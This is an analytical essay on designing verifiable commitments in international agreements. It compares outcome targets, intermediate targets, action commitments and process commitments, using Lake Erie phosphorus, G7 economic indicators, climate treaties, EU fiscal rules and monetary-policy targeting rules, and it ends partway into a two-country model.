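# Designing verifiable outcome targets for international agreements

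## What an outcome target is

An outcome target is a party's promise to achieve a particular value, or range of values, for something it can influence but cannot set directly, such as a country's yearly emissions, its inflation rate, or the amount of phosphorus its rivers carry into a lake it shares with a neighbour. An agreement can also include promises to take actions, such as raising a tax or closing a plant, and to follow procedures, such as writing a plan or admitting an auditor. An outcome target is verifiable if the parties can establish objectively whether one of them has broken it. Verifying this is hard, mainly because a party can miss its target despite doing everything right, or meet it despite being careless.

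### Why parties make joint promises

Countries negotiate mainly because their choices affect one another. Frankel (1990), in *Obstacles to Coordination, and a Consideration of Two Proposals to Overcome Them*, bases the case for coordinating monetary policy on these spillovers. A government that decides alone ignores the effects of its decision on others, and when every government does this, they can all end up worse off than necessary. Frenkel, Goldstein and Masson (1990), in *The Rationale for, and Effects of, International Economic Policy Coordination*, give the example of a worldwide slump. A country that stimulates its economy alone worsens its trade balance, so each country may hold back. If many stimulate their economies together, this constraint loosens for all of them.

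*The Economics of Shallow Lakes* (Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, 2000) quantifies this with a small model of a polluted lake shared by several communities. Each community gains from farming, which releases phosphorus, but loses when the water turns foul, because phosphorus feeds algae. The welfare of community *i* is ln(*aᵢ*) − *c·x*², where *aᵢ* is the phosphorus it releases, *x* is the phosphorus that ends up in the lake's algae, and *c* is the weight people give to clean water. The lake settles where the total release *a* equals *bx* − *x*²/(*x*² + 1). In this equation, *b* is the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus, and the fraction is the phosphorus that the lake itself puts back into circulation.

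With two communities, *b* = 0.6 and *c* = 1, the model gives the loads and phosphorus levels below. The welfare figures and the whole row for a lone cheat come from solving the same equations. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter.

| What the two communities do | Total release | Phosphorus in algae | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the best joint plan | 0.100 | 0.33 | −3.107 |
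| One cheats, the other keeps to the plan | 0.101 | 0.36 | −3.097 for the cheat, −3.128 for the other |
| Each decides alone, and the lake stays clear | 0.101 | 0.36 | −3.112 |
| Each decides alone, and the lake turns green | 0.211 | 1.51 | −4.53 |

If one community releases about 3 per cent more than its share while its neighbour keeps to the plan, it does better than it would under the plan and its neighbour does worse. But if both add that 3 per cent, the total comes to about 0.103, which is above the 0.1021 at which the lake flips from clear to green. Recovery is slow because the total must then fall to 0.0898 before the water clears again. These parameters vary a great deal among real lakes, and the model's lake is unusually close to the threshold. The general point is the ranking of the first three rows, in which each side prefers the joint plan to a free-for-all but would most like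 to be the only one breaking it.

The prospect of future bargains might hold a party to the plan. Frenkel and colleagues argue that when governments bargain repeatedly, keeping an agreement builds a reputation that makes later agreements possible. Verifiability matters because reputation only works if the other parties can tell who kept the agreement.

Spillovers create room for a useful agreement, but a joint plan helps only if it is a good one. Frankel reports an exercise with ten competing models of the world economy. He and a co-author varied which model American policymakers believed, which one policymakers in other countries believed, and which one was true, for a total of 1,000 combinations. Coordinated monetary policy left the United States better off in 546 of them and worse off in 321. Critics reasonably objected that real policymakers know they might be wrong and would hedge. When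 Frankel allowed for hedging, the United States gained even less often.

### Five terms, on a real lake

The United States and Canada share Lake Erie, which supplies drinking water to 11 million Americans and has summer blooms of blue-green algae, some of them toxic. Much of the phosphorus that causes the blooms comes from farmland along the Maumee River, which flows into the lake's western end.

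An *instrument* is something a party sets directly. On Lake Erie, the main instrument is money. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *U.S. Action Plan for Lake Erie* (2026) reports that federal and state agencies offered farmers in the western basin more than $400 million over a decade to take up conservation practices. The limit in a sewage plant's permit would be another instrument. An *action commitment* is a promise to set an instrument in a stated way regardless of the result, such as a promise to pay a certain subsidy every year whether or not the algae decline.

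A *process commitment* is a promise to have a procedure in place. EPA's *About the Nutrients Annex (Annex 4)* explains that the two countries promised to draw up domestic action plans for cutting phosphorus under the nutrients annex of their 2012 water-quality agreement. A government keeps that promise by producing the plan, even if the plan is useless.

People care about the bloom itself. The agencies want to keep its mass below 9,600 tonnes in nine years out of ten, according to *Lake Erie Water Quality Data*. The river's phosphorus load is the link between the fertiliser and the bloom. Scientists can measure it each spring, and it reliably predicts the summer's algae. A measurable variable between a cause and the final outcome is an *intermediate target*. In 2016 the two governments agreed to cut phosphorus loads by 40 per cent from their 2008 level. This limits total phosphorus to 860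 tonnes between March and July for the Maumee, and to 6,000 tonnes a year for the lake's central basin.

A promise to keep a river's load under 860 tonnes is also an *outcome target*, because no government sets that load directly. The two terms overlap because "intermediate" describes where a variable lies between the instrument and the final result, while "outcome target" describes the kind of promise a party has made about it. A promise about the bloom, which comes later in the causal chain, would also be an outcome target.

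It also matters whether anyone has committed to meeting the target. The 2012 agreement sets no date by which the two countries must reach their phosphorus goals, or even commit to reaching them, so neither can strictly be late. Ohio, Michigan and Ontario committed in a separate agreement to the 40 per cent cut by 2025, so critics can check their commitment against the data.

Central banking, where much of this vocabulary comes from, has the same chain. *The Value of Intermediate Targets in Implementing Monetary Policy* (Friedman, 1984) describes an American central bank that controls certain bank reserves or a short-term interest rate and ultimately wants stable prices and growth. The money supply lies in between. The central bank could influence it but not dictate it, because more than 40,000 financial institutions and millions of depositors also helped determine it. Friedman's test for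 an intermediate target is whether its movements provide information about the final result that is not already available elsewhere. The Maumee's spring load does fairly well by that test, because the reading comes before the summer bloom.

Domestic regulators face a similar choice. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) sorts rules by whether they govern a firm's planning, actions or output. A food-safety rule that makes each meat processor identify its own hazards and write its own control plan governs planning, so it resembles a process commitment. Rules that prescribe a technology resemble action commitments, and rules that cap contamination resemble outcome targets. The paper recommends planning rules where firms differ widely and their outputs are hard to monitor. An outcome target leaves each party free to find its own cheapest means, as does what monetary economists call a targeting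 rule, but it requires a result that someone can measure.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Arms-control specialists distinguish between monitoring, verification and enforcement, though people often call all three "verification". The distinction is useful in other fields too. Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* uses "monitoring" for gathering data relevant to an obligation and "verification" for the judgment, made by governments at the political level, of whether a party is complying. Enforcement follows verification and consists of incentives for keeping the agreement and sanctions for breaking it.

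On Lake Erie, monitoring means stream gauges, water samples and satellite images of the algae. Verification would mean deciding whether a spring load of, say, 1,100 tonnes puts anyone in breach, which can't be determined from measurements alone. For enforcement, EPA offers a new or updated action plan if the lake fails to improve.

There are reasons to give these jobs to different people. Under the treaties Ifft describes, an inspection team may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This makes the fieldwork less confrontational. It also reflects the limits of what inspectors can see, since they visit one place at one time and a sound judgment may need information from elsewhere. The American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear treaties had no independent judge. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, explain that each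 side collected data, with satellites and later also with inspections, and decided for itself whether the other had complied. They add that such decisions are almost always a matter of judgment and sometimes rest on political grounds.

One case shows how different detecting an activity can be from settling whether it violates an agreement. A 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed large early-warning radars only on a country's periphery, facing outward. In the early 1980s the United States spotted one being built near Krasnoyarsk, in the Siberian interior. The Soviet Union defended the radar for years, first saying it was for tracking objects in space and then proposing a definition of "periphery" that would have allowed it. It eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance.

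### Why a miss does not prove bad faith

The Soviet government chose where to build the Krasnoyarsk radar, but a government can't fully control a river's phosphorus load, which rises and falls with the rain. From 2013 to 2023, the load into Lake Erie's central basin met the 6,000-tonne target only in 2016, which *Lake Erie Water Quality Data* describes as a notably dry year. Michigan Public (2025) reports a similar pattern for the River Raisin and the upper Maumee, which between 2018 and 2023 reached the 40 per cent goal only in 2021, when little rain fell.

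A met target is therefore as hard to interpret as a missed one. A state that did nothing can meet its target because of a dry spring, while a few storms can make a state miss its target even if its farmers did everything asked of them. Phosphorus left in the soil and riverbeds by earlier generations also delays results by years or decades, so EPA warns against treating continued blooms as a lack of progress. The campaign group Alliance for the Great Lakes (2026) instead blames the failure to reach the 2025 goal on the states' reliance on voluntary measures.

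Both have a stake in their interpretation, and the raw loads don't show which is right. A statistical adjustment that removes most of the effect of river flow helps a little. After the adjustment, the Maumee's soluble phosphorus, the form algae use most easily, has fallen since 2012, while its total phosphorus seems to have risen since 2013. If good policy were working and only the rain hid it, both measures should have fallen. But soluble phosphorus matters more for the algae, so the Alliance's verdict does not clearly follow either.

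Economic promises have the same problem. At the 1978 Bonn summit, Japan and West Germany agreed to speed up their growth, and the United States agreed to tackle its inflation and its oil problem. The Iranian crisis of 1979 then raised oil prices, and many Germans came to see the joint expansion as a mistake that had contributed to inflation. Frankel concludes that a government that sets its instruments as agreed is not at fault when the economy responds unexpectedly. He recommends that governments commit to variables that they can largely control, that others can observe, and that are fairly close to their ultimate goals.

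In some treaties, states promise effort instead of results. The United Nations' *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) reproduces the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on states' climate duties. *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that the court distinguished obligations of conduct from obligations of result. A state breaches an obligation of conduct if it fails to use all the means at its disposal, whatever the outcome. Obligations of result are a broader category than outcome targets, because they include the duty to adopt national policies, which is closer to a process commitment. A standard of effort is fairer to unlucky states, but outsiders can measure a river more easily than they can judge whether a government has tried its best.

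Promising specific actions avoids that problem but brings back an older one, which is that the actions may not work. In a 2025 survey of 464 fields in the western Lake Erie basin, farmers tested the soil of 97 per cent as often as experts recommend, yet the Maumee River still carries too much phosphorus. The parties wanted a cleaner lake, but they could fully keep a promise about farming practices without getting one.

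A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time) faces the same difficulty if it promises that its systems will cause few serious incidents, because the number of incidents depends on customers, attackers and chance as well as on the company's own care. In a given year, a reckless company may have fewer serious incidents than a careful one, so a rival who sees only the count cannot tell which company took more care.

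## Choosing what to commit to

Parties can commit to a policy instrument, its final result, or any step in between. On Lake Erie, the United States and Canada could have promised a subsidy budget, a limit on fertiliser use, a limit on the phosphorus that rivers carry into the lake, or a maximum size for algal blooms. Bloom size depends heavily on the weather, so the countries could miss that target even if they cut pollution. Spending a promised budget would not guarantee any improvement in the lake.

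### Three conditions for a workable promise

Frankel sets three conditions for an agreement that governments will keep. He had monetary and fiscal policy in mind, but the conditions also make sense for agreements on rivers and emissions.

The agreement must be explicit about what each party owes. Enforcement is hard even when the terms are clear. Frankel remarks that when OPEC's oil ministers leave a meeting without setting production quotas, it is a safe bet that they won't hold back output. Explicit terms need not be legally binding. Bodansky explains in *Legally binding versus non-legally binding instruments* that a treaty can be very vague and a political declaration quite precise. The 1975 Helsinki declaration had no legal force, yet he counts it among the most successful human-rights agreements because regular review conferences kept attention on the Soviet bloc's record.

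Frankel's next condition is that the other parties can observe the promised variable and the government can control it, ideally through the same officials who negotiate the agreement. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) follows this principle when it lends. The borrowing country's finance minister signs a letter of intent containing "performance criteria", which tend to be variables like the growth of the monetary base (cash plus the reserves that banks hold at the central bank). The Fund tends to avoid the broader money supply, which also depends on what banks and their customers do. It is warier still of inflation, because a minister who missed an inflation target could always blame something else.

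A government can commit to a variable that it controls only roughly. If the parties review the promise once a year, it is enough that moving the instrument pushes the variable in a known direction without too long a delay. The government then has time to correct any drift, and its partners can fairly hold it responsible for a large miss at the end of the year.

The last condition is that the promised variable should be close to the final aim. If a shock breaks the link between the two, keeping the promise may do serious harm, and the government will break it. For example, from mid-1982 to mid-1986 the Federal Reserve let M1, a narrow measure of the money supply, grow by 10.3 per cent a year, far above its announced range. Nominal GNP, the value of everything the country produces at current prices, grew by only 8.0 per cent a year, so velocity, the ratio of nominal GNP to money, fell by about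 2.3 per cent a year. In the past it had risen by roughly 3 per cent a year. If the Federal Reserve had held money growth to 3 per cent and velocity had fallen just as fast, nominal GNP would have grown by only 0.7 per cent a year. Frankel reckons that the 1981–82 recession would then have lasted another five years. No government would accept that to keep a promise to its partners, and its partners would be unlikely to want it to.

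The variables a government can control most directly tend to be the least closely tied to the outcomes it wants. In Frankel's example, the monetary base affects the money supply, the money supply affects total spending, and total spending affects growth and inflation. Banks can disturb the first link, a change in how much money people want to hold can disturb the second, and an oil shock can disturb the third. A government that promises a figure for the monetary base can't blame these disturbances for a miss, but it may end up keeping its promise through a slump. If it promises an inflation rate, any of them can cause a miss. In a comment printed with Frankel's paper, Ralph Bryant agrees that this trade-off is unavoidable and that no variable is ideal.

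### Ten secret indicators

At their Tokyo summit in May 1986, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, decided that their finance ministers would follow ten indicators for each country. These were growth, inflation, unemployment, the interest rate, the government deficit, the current account, the trade balance, money growth, foreign reserves and the exchange rate. If a country deviated far from its intended course, the ministers were supposed to agree on a remedy. The list seems to have shrunk to six by the Venice summit a year later, and the US Treasury secretary, James Baker, then suggested adding a basket of commodities that included gold.

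Frankel thinks even six is too many, because each government had only two or three instruments. With that many readings, a government can always find some that support what it already wants to do. If growth is slow and inflation is high, for instance, it can cite the slow growth to justify cutting interest rates or the inflation to justify raising them.

The G7 also kept the target values secret. Frankel (1992), in *International Nominal Targeting (INT)*, describes how this affected a deal Baker struck with the Japanese finance minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, in September 1986. Japan apparently agreed to expand its budget. In return, Baker would stop talking down the dollar, and the United States repeated its usual promise to cut its deficit. Within months each side thought the other was falling short, but outsiders could not judge because nobody had published the exact terms. Frankel suggests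 that ministers may have kept the numbers secret because they feared speculators would exploit them, or because they wanted to avoid embarrassment when they missed them. He suspects that some meetings produced only a communiqué vague enough for each member to read as it liked, without any real agreement.

Jacob Frenkel (not Jeffrey Frankel) and colleagues judge the list more favourably. They describe it as a tool for discussion that helped ministers spot inconsistent plans, see whether policy was on track, gauge effects on other countries and argue from the same data. Officials widely agreed that the indicators should not trigger action automatically. Ten indicators are reasonable for discussion, and governments that rank their goals differently might not have accepted fewer. But on this reading, the G7 shared a set of statistics without making a verifiable promise.

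### One published target

Frankel's alternative, set out in *International Nominal Targeting*, is a single target for nominal demand, which is nominal GNP minus the balance on goods and services, or roughly what a country spends rather than what it produces. At each meeting, every G7 government would announce a loose target for its growth over five years and a firmer one for the coming year. There would be no formal penalties at first, but the targets would be public, and if a country missed by a wide margin, the others would note it disapprovingly at the next meeting. Frankel prefers demand to GNP because a government could raise its GNP by shutting out imports, at its neighbours' expense.

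The money supply, which is on the G7's list, is easier to control, but in the 1980s it diverged widely from spending. Its effects on other countries are also unclear. Simulations of a monetary expansion in twelve models of the world economy gave conflicting results on whether it would raise or lower output abroad. Bryant replies that the effects are probably small in either direction. Small effects would weaken Frankel's warning about harm, but they would also give a country little reason to bargain over its partners' money growth.

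The exchange rate is a poor target because governments have too little control over it. If the rate between the dollar and the German mark leaves its agreed band, it isn't clear which government has broken the agreement. Exchange rates also move so much for unexplained reasons that either government could plausibly say the movement was beyond its control.

Real growth, meaning growth after inflation, is close to what people want, but governments influence it less directly than they influence nominal demand. A government that pursued growth alone could also let inflation rise. Frankel also doubts that ministers would criticize a colleague whose economy had grown faster than planned. The government deficit is hard to commit to for a different reason, at least in the United States, where the Treasury secretary can't promise a budget that only Congress can pass.

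Frankel supports his choice with a small model. Supply shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil, have variance var(*u*), and velocity shocks have variance var(*v*). *a* is the weight society puts on stable prices relative to stable output, and *b* is how much output rises when prices are higher than people expected. The expected losses below omit a constant that is the same for both targets.

- With a fixed money supply, the loss is [(1 + *a*)·var(*u*) + (*a* + *b*²)·var(*v*)] / (1 + *b*)².
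- With a fixed nominal GNP, the loss is (1 + *a*)·var(*u*) / (1 + *b*)².

The velocity term disappears from the second line because the central bank adjusts the money supply to cancel velocity shocks. The nominal target therefore gives a smaller loss whatever the values of *a* and *b*. If both equal 1, the loss falls from (var(*u*) + var(*v*))/2 to var(*u*)/2.

However, the model assumes that the central bank can hit its target, which is what the control condition is meant to test. If the bank instead misses nominal GNP by a random error unrelated to supply shocks, the variance of that error takes the place of var(*v*) in the algebra. The nominal target is then better only if the central bank's misses are smaller than the swings in velocity. They probably would have been in the 1980s, but this is an empirical question, and Frankel says the next step is to test the plan in full models of the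 world economy. The G7 never adopted the plan, so there is no track record to check.

Frankel discusses a formula by the economist Bennett McCallum, under which the central bank would adjust the growth of the monetary base by a quarter of a percentage point for each point by which nominal GNP deviated from its path in the previous quarter. A formula like this, which sets the policy instrument from observed data, is called an *instrument rule*, and compliance with it would be very easy to check. But a central bank can forecast spending better if it also looks at credit and other early signals, so Frankel concludes that governments should follow a targeting rule instead, promising the target and choosing how to reach it.

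One serious objection to relying on a single indicator, from Frenkel and colleagues, is that it can lead a government to the wrong policy. Suppose countries have promised only to keep their exchange rates within a band, and one government borrows and spends too much. Its interest rates rise, foreign money flows in and its currency climbs towards the top of the band. To hold the currency down, the central bank loosens monetary policy, which further stimulates an economy that already has too much stimulus. A nominal demand target would avoid this mistake because the excess spending would show up in nominal demand. But the target doesn't constrain the mix of policies, so a country could meet it with large deficits and high interest rates. Frankel accepts this limit and says his plan would not have prevented the American deficits of the 1980s.

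Bryant's more basic objection is that policymakers have no good reason to base policy on one intermediate variable when they could use everything they know. He would rather have governments exchange forecasts, compare their models and study what would happen if each changed its policy. This seems sound as advice on running an economy, but Frankel is mainly asking what other governments can hold a country to, and exchanging forecasts gives them little to hold it to. The two ideas are compatible, since a government can consider many variables when setting policy and commit to a target for only one of them.

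### Promising actions instead

Climate negotiators faced the same choice and chose to promise results. In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, developed countries accepted limits on their greenhouse-gas emissions, to be met more than a decade later. The economist Thomas Schelling thought this was a mistake. His *What Makes Greenhouse Sense?* (2002) contrasts Kyoto with two arrangements that had worked. Members of NATO promised to raise troops, buy equipment and put them in particular places. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise to limit tariffs and subsidies, not to import a particular amount.

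Schelling objects to governments committing to results rather than actions, because nobody can tell until close to the deadline which countries are on course. Worse, a government may not know which policies would meet its target. The American target under the Kyoto Protocol required emissions about 25 to 30 per cent below their projected level, and the Senate would not approve a treaty without knowing what actions that involved. According to Schelling, no president could have told the Senate without a year's preparation, and the Clinton administration seems to have done none. A government that promises an action at least knows what it has promised, and its partners can see whether it follows through.

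WTO promises are also easier to enforce than emissions targets. If a country raises its steel tariff, the countries that sell it steel have a clear grievance and an obvious way to retaliate. A missed emissions target harms every country a little, and no particular country has the job of responding.

The comparison with NATO is weaker than it looks. Schelling explains in a 2005 article, also called *What Makes Greenhouse Sense?*, that the allies had to count troops and weapons because nobody could measure how much the Dutch or the Norwegians added to deterrence. Carbon emissions from fossil fuels are much easier to measure, so his case against Kyoto has to rest on governments' inability to predict and steer their emissions, which is Frankel's control condition. The political scientist David Victor has similarly argued that governments should promise policies they can deliver, because emissions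 depend so much on economic growth, technology and fuel prices.

The most developed proposal of this kind is a common carbon price. *Toward a Real Global Warming Treaty* (Cooper, 1998) argued for agreed taxes rather than emission targets. *An International Carbon Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation* (Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft) would let each country reach the agreed price through a tax, a market in emission permits or a mixture of the two. Countries would keep the revenue, so none would risk having to buy expensive permits from a rival.

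These three economists and the physicist David MacKay argue that a common price also makes countries more willing to act. They illustrate this with a game in which ten players each have $10 and can put money into a pot, which a referee doubles and shares equally among them. Each dollar paid in returns only 20 cents to the player who paid it, so selfish players pay nothing. If the referee instead makes everyone pay the lowest amount that anyone pledges, a player who pledges $10 will end up with between $10 and $20, so even a selfish player has no reason to pledge less.

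Matching pledges only works if a pledge means the same thing for every country. The Kyoto negotiators considered at least ten formulas for sharing out emission cuts, agreed on none, and set a separate figure for each country. A single price per tonne of emissions can apply to all. But real countries differ more than players in the game do, and if everyone matches the lowest pledge, the least willing country sets the level. Cramton and colleagues propose using a fund for poorer countries to win over reluctant ones.

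A carbon price is an action when a government sets it directly through a tax. In a permit market, the government sets the number of permits and traders determine the price, so a common carbon price would be an outcome target too for a country that chose permits.

### When a party keeps its word and the result fails

The obvious objection to Schelling is that a country can do what it promised and change very little. Aldy and Pizer, in *Comparing emission mitigation pledges*, warn of "fiscal cushioning", in which a government charges for carbon and quietly cuts other taxes on the same firms. If it charges a power company $50 for each tonne of carbon dioxide and cuts the company's fuel tax by the equivalent of $40, the official carbon price is $50 but the added incentive to burn less fuel is only $10. The other parties could detect this by looking at total energy prices, but those prices don't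 capture regulations such as efficiency standards, which matter a great deal in some countries.

Governments also can't tell from a price on emissions how many tonnes it will prevent. If drivers and factories respond less than expected, emissions can stay high even when every government charges the agreed price.

Measuring emissions doesn't solve the problem either, because emissions can fall by luck. Russia's emissions stayed well below their 1990 level after Kyoto because its economy had shrunk, which Aldy and Pizer point out had nothing to do with a serious climate policy. They compare several possible measures and find that the ones closest to a country's real effort, such as the emissions its policies avoided and what those policies cost, depend on models and debatable assumptions. The measures that anyone can check, such as total emissions, are the least informative about effort. They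 recommend publishing several measures side by side, as economists do when they describe the health of an economy. That is good advice for judging a country's effort, but writing a promise this way would bring back the G7's problem, because each government would point to whichever measure made it look best.

### The European Union's spending target

EU law limits a government's deficit to 3 per cent of GDP. This is an outcome target, because a recession cuts tax revenue and widens the deficit without any decision by the finance minister. Enforcement has been weak, and Schelling notes that France and Germany both broke the rule in 2004 without being punished. Later versions of the rules tried to remove the effect of recessions, but this depended on unreliable estimates of how far an economy was from its full capacity.

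A reform in 2024 kept the 3 per cent limit and made *net expenditure* the single operational indicator for judging whether a government is following its multi-year budget plan. Net expenditure is government spending minus items that a finance minister can't easily control or that would distort the comparison. These include interest payments, the part of unemployment benefits that rises in a recession, spending covered by EU funds, and one-off costs. The calculation also adjusts for changes in tax policy, so a government can spend more if it raises taxes and must spend less if it cuts them.

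The measure does well on Frankel's first two conditions. Each government has a published path for the growth of its net expenditure and controls most of what the measure counts. The measure is weaker on closeness, because the rules are meant to keep public debt in check, and debt can still rise if the economy grows less than expected or interest rates go up.

The Council, where the member governments meet, approved the first spending paths in early 2025, just as many governments were deciding to spend more on defence. By October it had allowed 16 of the 27 members to exceed their paths for that purpose, by up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year until 2028. For those countries, the path was not a firm ceiling on total spending in 2025 or 2026. But the exemption is public, covers only one kind of spending, and has a limit and an end date, so the other members can still check compliance. The indicator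 has also supported at least one clear finding. In July 2025 the Council concluded that Romania had not done enough to correct its excessive deficit, because its net expenditure was growing well above the agreed rate.

### A guide to choosing

When parties know too little to promise a number or an action, committing to a process for reaching decisions can be a sensible start. Schelling describes how European governments divided American aid under the Marshall Plan. Each government documented its economy in detail, and teams of officials cross-examined one another. They had no formula and never quite reached agreement, but they came close enough to accept a compromise that two respected officials proposed. It helped that the United States was insisting on a deal. NATO then used the same procedure to share out military burdens. AI companies have mostly made process commitments, but these are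 only worthwhile if the process leads to decisions.

| Promise | Best when | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome at the end of the chain | Parties can measure the result and luck plays a small part | Luck hides both effort and neglect | A maximum size of algal bloom |
| Intermediate target | A measurable variable responds to policy and reliably predicts the result | A shock breaks the link to the result | Nominal demand, or a river's phosphorus load |
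| Action | Parties know which actions work and can observe them | Other policies cancel the action, or it achieves too little | A carbon tax, or a limit on tariffs |
| Process | Parties don't yet know which number or action to promise | Parties follow the procedure and change nothing | Cross-examination of national plans |

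## Deriving each party's target from the joint aim

Two governments may agree that they want steady prices and steady output in both countries without knowing what each should promise. The joint aim makes a poor promise because neither country controls it alone, and each can blame the other if it is missed. They therefore have to derive a separate target for each country from the joint aim. Economists have done this in full for two central banks and found that, under some strong assumptions, each bank needs to make a promise only about its own economy.

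### Rules for instruments and rules for targets

The method grew out of a debate about how a single central bank should bind itself. The best-known proposal is the Taylor rule, which the economist John Taylor published in 1993. It sets the short-term interest rate *i* from inflation π and the output gap *y*, the percentage by which output exceeds the economy's potential:

i = 4 + 1.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

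If inflation is 3 per cent and output is 1 per cent below potential, the interest rate should be 5 per cent. This is an instrument rule, which a clerk could apply without exercising judgment.

Svensson (2003), in *What Is Wrong with Taylor Rules?*, argues that central banks should commit to targeting rules instead. A *general targeting rule* states the bank's objective, for example to keep this loss as small as possible now and in future:

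L = ½[(π − π̄)² + λy²]

Here π̄ is the inflation target and λ is the weight the bank puts on steady output relative to steady inflation. Because the terms are squared, missing the inflation target by two points is four times as bad as missing it by one.

A *specific targeting rule* states a condition that inflation and output, or their forecasts, must satisfy. The Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank used a simple one. They set the interest rate so that forecast inflation about two years ahead equalled the target, and they had to work out for themselves which rate would achieve that.

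A bank can derive a specific rule from its objective by comparing two trade-offs. The loss function gives the amount of output the bank would be willing to sacrifice for slightly lower inflation, and a model of the economy gives the amount it would actually have to sacrifice. If it would accept a bigger sacrifice than it needs to make, it should push inflation down further. The best policy is the one where the two amounts are equal. In a standard model where firms look ahead when they set prices, this gives

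π(t) − π̄ = −(λ/α)[y(t) − y(t−1)]

where *t* is the current period and α is how strongly the output gap pushes up inflation. Inflation may exceed its target only while the output gap is falling, and by an amount in proportion to the fall.

### What outsiders can check

For Svensson too, verifying a rule means establishing "objectively and unequivocally" whether the central bank is departing from it. This matters because a bank is often tempted to break its commitments. If firms believe the bank will keep output low for a while after a shock, they raise prices less today. Once they have done so, the bank would rather let output recover early.

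The best possible instrument rule fails Svensson's test. Even in a model with only two main equations, the formula combines a part that looks like the Taylor rule with a sum of the bank's forecasts, for every future period, of everything the model leaves out, and outsiders could not reconstruct that sum.

The Taylor rule is easy to check, but it can be far from the best policy. It ignores the exchange rate and foreign demand, which matter greatly to a small trading country, and it leaves no room for judgment. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates before the stock market crash of 1987, but cut them afterward to keep the financial system supplied with cash. A strict formula based on inflation and output would not have allowed this. Taylor regards his rule as a guideline that a bank may depart from with good reason. Svensson replies that nobody has written rules for when to depart,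 so outsiders can't judge whether a departure was appropriate. Partners in an international agreement would have the same difficulty judging each other's departures.

Svensson says that targeting rules are easier to verify than the *optimal* instrument rule and can still bring the economy close to the best outcome. He does not say that they are easier to verify than the Taylor rule, and they probably aren't. Their advantage is that the bank puts its judgment into its forecasts rather than the rule, so the rule can stay short.

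Specific targeting rules are also easier to verify than general ones. An outsider who knows only the bank's objective has to judge whether its forecasts strike a reasonable balance between inflation and output, as Svensson did when he reviewed New Zealand's monetary policy. At the time, no inflation-targeting bank had published its λ. But even a specific rule has a weakness if it refers to forecasts, because the bank usually makes them itself. A bank that wanted to let inflation rise could publish an optimistic forecast, and its partners would find out only when the results came in.

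### McCallum and Nelson's objections

McCallum and Nelson (2004), in *Targeting vs. Instrument Rules for Monetary Policy*, dispute most of this. One of their objections is that an objective is not a rule, because two banks with the same objective but different models will act differently in the same circumstances. Svensson (2005), in *Targeting versus Instrument Rules for Monetary Policy*, largely conceded the point and said he was inclined to call a general targeting rule a "targeting regime" in future. This also complicates verification, because partners who don't know which model a bank uses can't tell from its actions whether it is pursuing the agreed objective.

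Their more serious objection is that a specific targeting rule is the best policy only in the model it came from. They cite Andrew Levin and John Williams, who took the best rule for each of three models of the economy and tried it in the other two. The table shows how much larger the loss was than the smallest achievable in the model where the rule was tried. The first figure in each pair is for a bank that puts no weight on output, and the second is for one with λ = 0.5.

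| Rule designed for | Used in the New Keynesian model | Used in Fuhrer's model | Used in Rudebusch and Svensson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Keynesian model | – | 95% or 150% | Explosive swings |
| Fuhrer's model | 173% or 130% | – | Explosive swings |
| Rudebusch and Svensson's model | 219% or 254% | 146% or 128% | – |

In Svensson's 2003 paper, for example, the minus sign in the targeting rule above becomes a plus if current inflation depends on past inflation instead of expected inflation. Two parties who disagreed about how firms set prices would therefore want opposite promises from each other.

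McCallum and Nelson prefer a simple instrument rule that does tolerably well in many models. Svensson answers that a simple targeting rule can be robust too. Milton Friedman's proposal to keep the broad money supply growing at a fixed rate is a targeting rule, because a central bank influences broad money but doesn't set it. Svensson's reply seems fair, since the losses in the table come from rules tuned to a single model and so are evidence against fine-tuning, not against targeting rules in general. Svensson adds that the principle of equating the two trade-offs holds in every model. That is true, but partners can't check whether a bank is following it until they agree on the numbers to put into it.

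The two sides also disagree about whether an instrument rule could imitate a targeting rule. McCallum and Nelson suggest a formula that moves the interest rate by perhaps fifty times the size of any departure from the targeting condition. Svensson had warned that small mistakes would then cause wild swings in interest rates. McCallum and Nelson simulated such mistakes and found no such swings, but in their simulations everybody learns of the mistake before the bank sets the rate. Svensson points out that a bank that knew of its mistake would correct it. If nobody notices, rounding the calculation to the nearest tenth of a percentage point would move the interest rate by 1.25 points on average, while banks seldom change it by more than half a point. McCallum and Nelson defend their assumption as the one in Svensson's own model, but his later version is more realistic.

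Their argument about what central banks actually do is stronger. Svensson had objected that no bank had ever committed itself to an instrument rule. They reply that none had announced an explicit objective function either, so none had committed itself to an optimal targeting rule. The Bank of England's rule about its two-year forecast shows that a bank can follow a simple targeting rule without publishing λ, but nobody had derived that rule as the best policy.

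### From one loss function to two promises

In *Implementing international monetary cooperation through inflation targeting*, Benigno and Benigno (2008) extend this reasoning to two countries, "home" and "foreign". People in each country buy goods from both. Firms have some market power, set prices in their own currency, and can change them only from time to time.

Two kinds of shock hit these economies. A productivity shock changes the efficient level of output but creates no conflict, because both banks can hold producer prices steady and let the exchange rate adjust. A mark-up shock, such as a change in the tax on firms' revenue, raises prices without changing the efficient level of output. The bank then has to accept some inflation, some lost output or both, and its choice affects the other country through the relative price of their goods.

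The joint aim is the welfare of everyone in both countries. Apart from a constant factor, the loss in each period is approximately

n·y² + (1−n)·y′² + n(1−n)θψ·q² + (nσ/κ)·π² + ((1−n)σ/κ′)·π′²

A prime marks the foreign country. The other symbols are:

- *n* is the home country's share of the total population.
- *y* is the gap between output and its efficient level, and π is the inflation rate of goods produced in the country.
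- *q* is the gap between the relative price of foreign goods and its efficient level.
- θ is how readily people switch between home and foreign goods, and σ is how readily they switch among goods made in the same country.
- ρ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, and η is how quickly extra production becomes a burden.
- κ is how strongly costs feed into prices.
- ψ is short for (1 − ρθ)/(ρ + η).

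The banks can't choose these outcomes freely. Three equations constrain them, where *u* is the mark-up shock, β is a discount factor slightly below 1, and E means "expected":

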